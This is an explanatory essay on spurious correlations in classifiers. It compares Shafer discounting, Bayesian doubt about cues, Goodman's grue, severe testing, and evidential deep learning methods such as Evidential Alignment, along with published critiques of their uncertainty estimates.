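Shafer's theory has a separate operation, called discounting, for evidence from an unreliable source. If the source has reliability r, between 0 and 1, discounting multiplies the mass the source commits by r and leaves the rest uncommitted. Sand commits a mass of 0.947 to "camel". With a reliability of 0.2, it commits only 0.189, and its Shafer weight falls from 2.94 to 0.21.

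The next table applies several reliabilities to the ground and leaves the outline unchanged. The figures are illustrative and don't come from an experiment.

| Reliability of the ground | Shafer's weight of the ground | Probability of camel, camel-like outline on sand | Probability of camel, camel-like outline on grass | Conflict on grass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.94 | 99.4% | 32% | 0.84 |
| 0.8 | 1.42 | 97% | 69% | 0.67 |
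| 0.5 | 0.64 | 94% | 83% | 0.42 |
| 0.2 | 0.21 | 92% | 88% | 0.17 |
| 0 | 0 | 90% | 90% | 0 |

With a reliability of 0.2, the classifier always follows the outline and is right 90% of the time in both places. Compared with no discounting, its average loss rises from 0.12 to 0.29 on the original collection and falls from 0.79 to 0.33 in the zoo. Discounting lowers the confidence on sand, where the conflict did not reveal a problem, but it worsens predictions on pictures from the original source.

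Discounting also limits how much a cue can contribute. A source with a reliability of 0.2 cannot commit more than 0.2 of the mass, so its weight cannot exceed −ln 0.8 = 0.22, however well it predicted the label in training. But this limit holds only if the developer discounts all cues with the same weakness as a group. If each of the ten patches of sand has a reliability of 0.2 and the developer discounts them one by one, their weights add up to 2.1. The probability of "camel" is then 98.7% on sand and 52% on grass, so most of the problem returns.

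Bayes' rule can give a similar result without Dempster–Shafer theory. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the ground predicts the species as well as it did in the original collection, and an 80% chance that the two are unrelated and sand and grass are equally common. Sand then appears behind 59% of camels and 41% of cows, and the probability of a camel is 93% on sand and 86% on grass. Most of the benefit therefore comes from allowing for doubt about the cue rather than from the choice of formalism.

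Neither method can derive the 20% from the original collection, because the ground matched the species in 95% of those pictures and giving it less than its full weight only raises the loss there. The developer has to get the figure from elsewhere, such as knowledge of where people keep camels, or data from several environments in which the relationship between ground and species varies. The developer also has to know which features represent the ground.

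### Two cues that always agree

More data can reveal how reliable a cue is only if the cue sometimes disagrees with the core feature. A puzzle that the philosopher Nelson Goodman described in the 1950s illustrates this. An object is "grue" if someone examines it before a chosen future date and it is green, or if nobody does and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the observations fit "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. But the two hypotheses disagree about emeralds first examined after that date.

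Now suppose that in a collection of pictures, every animal shaped like a camel stands on sand and every animal shaped like a cow stands on grass. One rule says that the shape indicates the species with 99% probability, and another says the same of the ground. Both rules give every label in the collection the same probability, so each picture provides a weight of ln 1 = 0 for one rule over the other. If a developer multiplies the importance of picture i by any number c_i, the total is

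Σ_i c_i × 0 = 0.

Reweighting these pictures therefore cannot favour the shape over the background. This is why methods that reweight rare examples failed on Waterbirds when the training set contained no birds on the "wrong" background.

One response to Goodman is to exclude artificial properties such as "grue" from scientific hypotheses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that this approach has had little success, partly because ordinary properties can also change at a threshold, as water does when it freezes. Excluding artificial properties would not help with the camels either, because "standing on sand" is as ordinary a property as "shaped like a camel".

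If the data cannot distinguish the two rules, the final odds between them equal the initial odds, so any preference must come from a prior probability. A Bayesian can say that "green" is more probable than "grue" from the start, but that leaves open why it should be. Keynes similarly argues in *Pure Induction*, a chapter of the *Treatise*, that repeated instances can strengthen a generalisation only if it already has some probability from another source.

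In a neural network, simplicity bias and regularisation act somewhat like a prior, and they may favour relying on the background. A developer can counter this by using knowledge that the pictures do not contain, for example by pasting the animals onto other backgrounds.

Pictures in which the cues disagree can distinguish the two rules above much faster than many more pictures in which they agree. One camel on grass has a weight of ln(0.99/0.01) = 4.6 in favour of the shape rule. Even if the initial odds favoured the ground rule by 1,000 to 1, two such pictures would change them to about 10 to 1 in favour of the shape rule. A real network usually needs many more such pictures, because it does not choose between two ready-made rules and can memorise a few exceptions.

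### Severe tests

The philosopher Deborah Mayo, author of *Error and the Growth of Experimental Knowledge* (1996), proposes a standard of evidence that does not use prior probabilities. Data support a claim only if the claim has passed a severe test, one it would very probably have failed if it were false. Fitting the data well is not enough if a false claim would have fit them just as well.

To test whether a classifier recognises camels by their shape, a developer runs it on new pictures from the original source, and it is right 95% of the time. A classifier that used only the ground would do equally well, so this test is not severe. A better test uses 20 pictures of camels on grass and requires at least 15 correct answers. A classifier that uses shape and is right 90% of the time has a 99% chance of passing. One that uses only the ground gets every picture wrong, and one that guesses has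 a 2% chance of passing.

A Bayesian would agree that the second test is better, because its result has very different probabilities under the competing hypotheses. The two approaches differ more clearly over how the developer arrived at the result. Suppose the developer tries 50 classifiers that all guess independently and reports one that passes. The chance that at least one passes is 65%, so the procedure is no longer a severe test. But the chance that any particular guessing classifier gets 15 pictures right is still 2%, so a Bayesian has to allow for the search in another way, for example by including the selection in the description of the evidence or giving each classifier a low prior probability of being good.

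Severity applies to claims about a classifier, such as "it does not rely on the ground". It gives no probability that a particular animal is a camel, so it doesn't replace the weights of evidence inside the classifier. It also depends on which errors the developer thinks to test for. A classifier that passes the test on grass might still rely on a fence that appears only in pictures of camels. But a severe test can provide a reason from outside the training data to trust one cue more than another, which discounting needs.

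Vandenburgh (2023), in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, applies another standard, from the philosophical study of knowledge. A belief is "safe" if it could not easily have been wrong. Someone who reads a stopped clock at the moment it happens to be right has a true belief, but not a safe one. Vandenburgh's main example is a network that detects Covid-19 in chest X-rays. Its positive and negative training images came from different collections, and it relied partly on the amount of space above the patient's shoulders. Vandenburgh argues that even if such a network is usually right, its users do not know that its answers are correct, because a patient in a slightly different position might have received a different answer.

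By this standard, the camel classifier's correct answer on sand is unsafe if the same animal could easily have been standing on grass. That is realistic in a zoo but unlikely in a survey of the Sahara, so whether the answer is safe depends on where the classifier is used, even when its confidence is the same.

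## Evidential Alignment: using estimated uncertainty to reduce reliance

An ordinary classifier gives one probability for each class. In Keynes's terms, this shows the balance of the evidence but not its amount. In 2018 Murat Sensoy, Lance Kaplan and Melih Kandemir introduced evidential deep learning (EDL), which trains a network to output both. Evidential Alignment, a method from 2025, uses the resulting uncertainty estimates to retrain classifiers that rely on a spurious feature, without needing group labels.

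### From evidence to uncertainty

For each of K classes, the network outputs a number e_k of at least zero, called the "evidence" for that class. These numbers set the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, which describes how plausible each possible set of class probabilities is:

α_k = e_k + 1, S = α_1 + … + α_K.

The predicted probability of class k is α_k/S, and the uncertainty is u = K/S. The table gives invented examples with two classes. Under the Dirichlet distribution, there is a 95% chance that the range contains the true probability of "camel".

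| Evidence for camel | Evidence for cow | Probability of camel | 95% range | Uncertainty u |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 3% to 98% | 1 |
| 49 | 49 | 50% | 40% to 60% | 0.02 |
| 8 | 0 | 90% | 66% to 99.7% | 0.20 |
| 80 | 8 | 90% | 83% to 95% | 0.02 |

The formula treats evidence as a count of observations. If someone with no prior opinion about a coin sees eight heads and no tails, Bayes' rule gives the distribution in the third row. The numbers also fit Dempster–Shafer theory, where e_k/S is the mass committed to class k and u is the uncommitted mass.

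### The two stages

Evidential Alignment starts from a network that developers have trained in the ordinary way and changes only its last layer, as Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR) does. Both stages use one half of the validation set:

1. Train the last layer to output evidence. For an image with label y, the loss is −ln(α_y/S) + λ KL(Dir(α) ‖ Dir(1)). The first term is the usual cross-entropy. The second is a penalty that measures how far the Dirichlet distribution is from the one with no evidence. Its strength λ rises to 1 early in training.
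2. Retrain the last layer on the same images, drawing equally often from each class. The loss is w × cross-entropy + β × (squared change in the layer's weights since stage 1). The weight w is 1 if the classifier from stage 1 was right about the image, and u if it was wrong.

The developers used the other half of the validation set to choose the settings with the highest worst-class accuracy. This again requires no group labels.

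### Results with the same validation data

Worst-group accuracy rose from 72.6% to 92.2% on Waterbirds and from 47.2% to 84.4% on CelebA. On CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays with groups based on race and gender, it rose from 22.0% to 73.6%, while average accuracy fell from 90.8% to 79.9%.

The table compares Evidential Alignment with two methods that also retrain the last layer on half the validation set. Comparing it with methods that never train on validation images would be unfair, because those images often contain more exceptions to the correlation.

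| Method | Group labels for validation images | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments | CheXpert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | – | 72.6% | 47.2% | 67.9% | 57.4% | 22.0% |
| SELF | to choose settings | 93.0% | 83.9% | 70.7% | 79.1% | – |
| DFR | to retrain and choose settings | 92.9% | 88.3% | 70.8% | 81.8% | 72.7% |
| Evidential Alignment | none | 92.2% | 84.4% | 74.5% | 80.2% | 73.6% |

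Evidential Alignment performs about as well as DFR, except on MultiNLI, where it is clearly better, and CelebA, where it is clearly worse. This is still useful in practice because Evidential Alignment doesn't need group labels.

The sizes of the gains are less certain. Other studies report results from 41% to 73% for ordinary training on CelebA, so the 37-point gain depends heavily on the baseline. For CheXpert, the developers list only 54 test images without a medical finding, across six combinations of race and gender. If that count is right, at least one of these groups has nine images or fewer, so one image changes its accuracy by at least 11 points.

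### Where the improvement comes from

According to its developers, the method works because high uncertainty identifies the images that a biased classifier gets wrong, so the second stage can concentrate on them. They report that uncertainty correlated with the true groups on all their datasets. In a version of Colored MNIST with only the digits 1 and 8, the most uncertain images clustered around the rare combinations of digit and colour. Accuracy on the worst of these combinations rose from 3.7% to 84.6%.

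But under the published formula, a misclassified image never counts for more than a correctly classified one, although the developers describe the formula as upweighting misclassified images. This is because every α_k is at least 1, so S is at least K and u is at most 1. Just Train Twice, by contrast, counted each misclassified Waterbirds image a hundred times.

The formula also gives the least weight to the most confident mistakes, which are typical of images where a strong spurious feature points to the wrong class. Half of the Waterbirds validation set contains about 67 waterbirds on land and 67 on water. If the classifier from stage 1 gets 20 of those on land wrong, each with an uncertainty of 0.2, their total weight falls from 20 to 4, and the whole group's from 67 to 51. If all the waterbirds on water keep their full weight, the weighting makes water slightly more typical of waterbirds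 again. Such weights might be useful against mislabelled images, but they work against the method's purpose.

The penalty in stage 1 probably keeps this effect small. Consider an image whose class is certain, and suppose the last layer could set the evidence for each image freely. The evidence for the wrong class should then be zero. If a is the Dirichlet parameter of the correct class, the loss at λ = 1 is

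ln(a + 1) + 1/a − 1.

This is lowest at a = 1.62, which gives evidence of 0.62, a probability of 62% and an uncertainty of 0.76. Less predictable images get less evidence, so all the weights for mistakes would lie between 0.76 and 1. A real last layer can't adjust each image separately, so its weights will vary more. But the calculation suggests that stage 2 may differ little from retraining with equal weights.

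On Waterbirds, retraining with equal weights should already work well. The validation set contains 467 landbirds on land, 466 on water, and 133 waterbirds on each background, so drawing equally often from each class also draws equally often from all four groups, as DFR does using group labels. Even stage 1 uses these images, in which the background is uncorrelated with the type of bird, so the classifier whose uncertainty it measures has already lost some of its bias. Worst-group accuracy also rose with the number of images, from 83.0% with a tenth of the validation set (about 120 images) to 92.2% with half.

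CelebA is a harder test, because its validation set has the same correlation as its training set. Only 6% of the blond people in CelebA are men. Balancing the classes still helps, since only about 15% of the portraits show blond people, which lowers the log-odds of "blond" by about 1.7. Balancing removes that disadvantage for men and women alike. When the parts of the method were tested separately on CelebA, class balancing alone improved worst-group accuracy somewhat. Combining it with the penalty on evidence and the penalty on changing the layer's weights improved it much more.

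That experiment did not include a version with every w set to 1, so the results show that retraining the last layer on these images works, but not that the uncertainty estimates help.

### Why low uncertainty need not mean more knowledge

Researchers distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the outcome, such as the next toss of a fair coin. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, such as not knowing whether the coin is fair, and more data can reduce it. Users of EDL often treat u as a measure of epistemic uncertainty.

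Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022), in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*, argue that training by minimising a loss cannot produce such a measure. Suppose one person sees two heads in three tosses and another sees 2,000 in 3,000. If neither has a prior opinion, Bayes' rule gives an uncertainty of 0.4 for the first and 0.0007 for the second. Many versions of EDL instead minimise the loss averaged over the Dirichlet distribution. Without a penalty, the loss is lowest in both cases when the distribution is concentrated entirely at a heads probability of two thirds, so the uncertainty is zero even after three tosses.

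This happens because spreading the distribution raises the average loss. If heads comes up, a distribution split evenly between 50% and 90% has an average loss of 0.40, while a single prediction of 70% has a loss of 0.36. The underlying difficulty is that the data show outcomes, such as heads or tails, but not the correct amount of doubt. An ordinary classifier's target is the true probability, but Bengs and colleagues point out that epistemic uncertainty has no such target. Epistemic uncertainty also depends on what the learner assumed beforehand.

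Evidential Alignment uses a different loss, which averages the probabilities before taking the logarithm, so spreading the distribution does not increase the loss. The theorem offered in support of stage 1 concerns the other kind of loss. *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues, 2024) shows that this creates another problem, because many Dirichlet distributions then fit the labels equally well. In the table of examples, evidence of 8 and 0 gives the same probability, and therefore the same cross-entropy, as evidence of 80 and 8, although the uncertainties differ by a factor of nine.

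Only the penalty can choose between them. It is 1.31 for the smaller amounts of evidence and 2.07 for the larger ones, so training favours the smaller, whatever the number of training images. With two classes, the penalty for any given probability is lowest when the less likely class has no evidence at all. The uncertainty is then

u = 2 × (1 − confidence),

which adds nothing to the confidence. Real training only approximates this result, but it could explain why uncertainty was higher for the rare groups. A classifier that combines the bird with the background will often be less confident when the two disagree.

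Jürgens and colleagues describe the penalty as setting an "uncertainty budget" for the training data, whose size depends on λ. To test whether the uncertainty is realistic, they drew 100 training sets from the same artificial source and trained an ordinary network on each. The variation between these networks shows how much a prediction depends on the particular sample. The ranges from EDL differed substantially from this variation, especially for inputs outside the training range, and changing λ did not remove the difference. Without a penalty, the version that averages the probabilities first also gave very different amounts of evidence across 40 training runs on the same 1,000 examples.

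Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, show that several popular versions of EDL aim at the same kind of fixed target. For those that use the logarithmic loss with a uniform prior, the ideal parameters for an input are

α_k = 1 + (true probability of class k)/λ.

The true probabilities add up to 1, so the total S is K + 1/λ for every input from the training source. With two classes and λ = 0.1, the uncertainty is 2/12, or 0.17, for both an obvious camel and an animal too blurred to identify. It stays at 0.17 even with unlimited data, when epistemic uncertainty should fall to zero.

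EDL can still be good at flagging unfamiliar inputs, and Shen and colleagues conclude that EDL methods work mainly as detectors of such inputs. Jürgens and colleagues add that detection only requires the uncertainty estimates to rank inputs usefully, not to be accurate. This helps only to a limited extent with spurious correlations, because a familiar background can make an unfamiliar image look familiar. Shen and colleagues propose measuring disagreement between models trained on different resamples of the data and training a single EDL network to reproduce it. This brings back some of the computation that EDL was meant to avoid.

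### Replies and tests from 2026

Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Evidential Deep Learning*, defend EDL as a generalised form of Bayesian inference. They interpret u as "distributional" uncertainty, the spread of the class probabilities for one fixed network, which leaves out uncertainty about the network's weights. They accept that u doesn't fall to zero as the data grow. Their reply gives u a clearer meaning but concedes the critics' main point.

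They also found that u closely followed two established measures of distributional uncertainty, while disagreement between separately trained networks followed a different trend. The three measures should agree, because they come from the same Dirichlet distribution and shrink roughly in proportion to 1/S. The different trend in network disagreement is more informative, because it supports the view that u does not measure uncertainty about the model.

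*Can We Trust Our Models?* (Hoarau, 2026) proposes a test for stated epistemic uncertainty. Suppose one network gives each picture in a set a 60% probability of showing a camel, and another gives each 80%. The variance of the two predictions is 0.01. If 70% of the pictures show camels, the average squared error of the predictions is also 0.01, so the networks pass. If 90% show camels, the error is 0.05 and they fail.

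In the original comparison, methods with similar accuracy differed widely on this test. Bayesian logistic regression was almost perfect on simple artificial data but did poorly on photographs, where its assumptions did not hold. Hoarau didn't test EDL but repeats the critics' conclusion that it is unsuitable for measuring epistemic uncertainty.

Even passing the test would not answer the critics. Two networks that predict 40% and 100% also pass if 70% of the pictures show camels, since the variance and the average squared error are both 0.09. The average squared error always equals the variance plus the squared error of the mean prediction, so the variance cancels out when the test compares the two. The test checks whether the mean is right for each combination of predictions, which is stricter than ordinary calibration, but it can't show whether the spread is too wide or too narrow.

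Other researchers have tried to correct the evidence itself. *Fairness-Aware Multi-View Evidential Learning with Adaptive Prior* reports that networks tend to assign too much evidence to classes with many training examples, and adjusts the starting evidence for each class during training. *Calibrating LLMs with Information-Theoretic Evidential Deep Learning* (2025) limits how much information the evidence can carry, to suppress "spurious information". But a cue such as sand is simple and predicts the label well in the training data, so this limit may well preserve it.

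Barker, Bethell and Gerasimou (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Quantification via Conflict-Aware Evidential Deep Learning*, make several altered versions of each input and adjust the estimated uncertainty according to how much the network's outputs differ, without retraining. Whether this would expose a spurious feature depends on the alterations. For a photo of a camel on sand, changing the background would test whether the classifier relies on the sand, but mirroring the photo would not, because the sand would still be there.

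### Whether the network's "evidence" is evidence

In confirmation theory, an observation is evidence for a hypothesis because of a relation between the two, such as the likelihood ratio behind Good's weight. EDL doesn't calculate such a ratio. Its evidence is whatever output lowers the training loss, and the penalty strongly affects its size. Evidential Alignment's loss is lowest when even a picture whose class is certain gets evidence of only 0.62. If λ were 0.01 instead of 1, the best value would be about 99 for the same picture and the same information about it.

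EDL's total evidence is closer in form to Keynes's "weight", the amount of evidence. A Bayesian updates a Dirichlet distribution by adding counts of actual observations to its parameters. For Peirce's evenly split samples, the uncertainty would be 2/4 with two beans and 2/1,002 with 1,000. As Liu and colleagues explain, EDL replaces these counts with "pseudo-counts" from the network. Evidence of 80 for "camel" is meant to be equivalent to 80 observed camels, but the network doesn't get that number by counting camels. Some variants come closer to real counts by estimating how many training examples of each class have internal features similar to the input's.

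Real counts would still not reveal a spurious correlation. In 1,000 pictures from the original camel collection, about 70 show a camel-like outline on grass, and about 22 of those are camels and 48 are cows. Adding these counts to a uniform prior gives a 33% probability of a camel and an uncertainty of 0.03. The estimate is sound for pictures from the same source, and ten times as many pictures would lower the uncertainty to 0.003. But in the zoo, where the ground has nothing to do with the species, 90% of animals with a camel-like outline on grass are camels.
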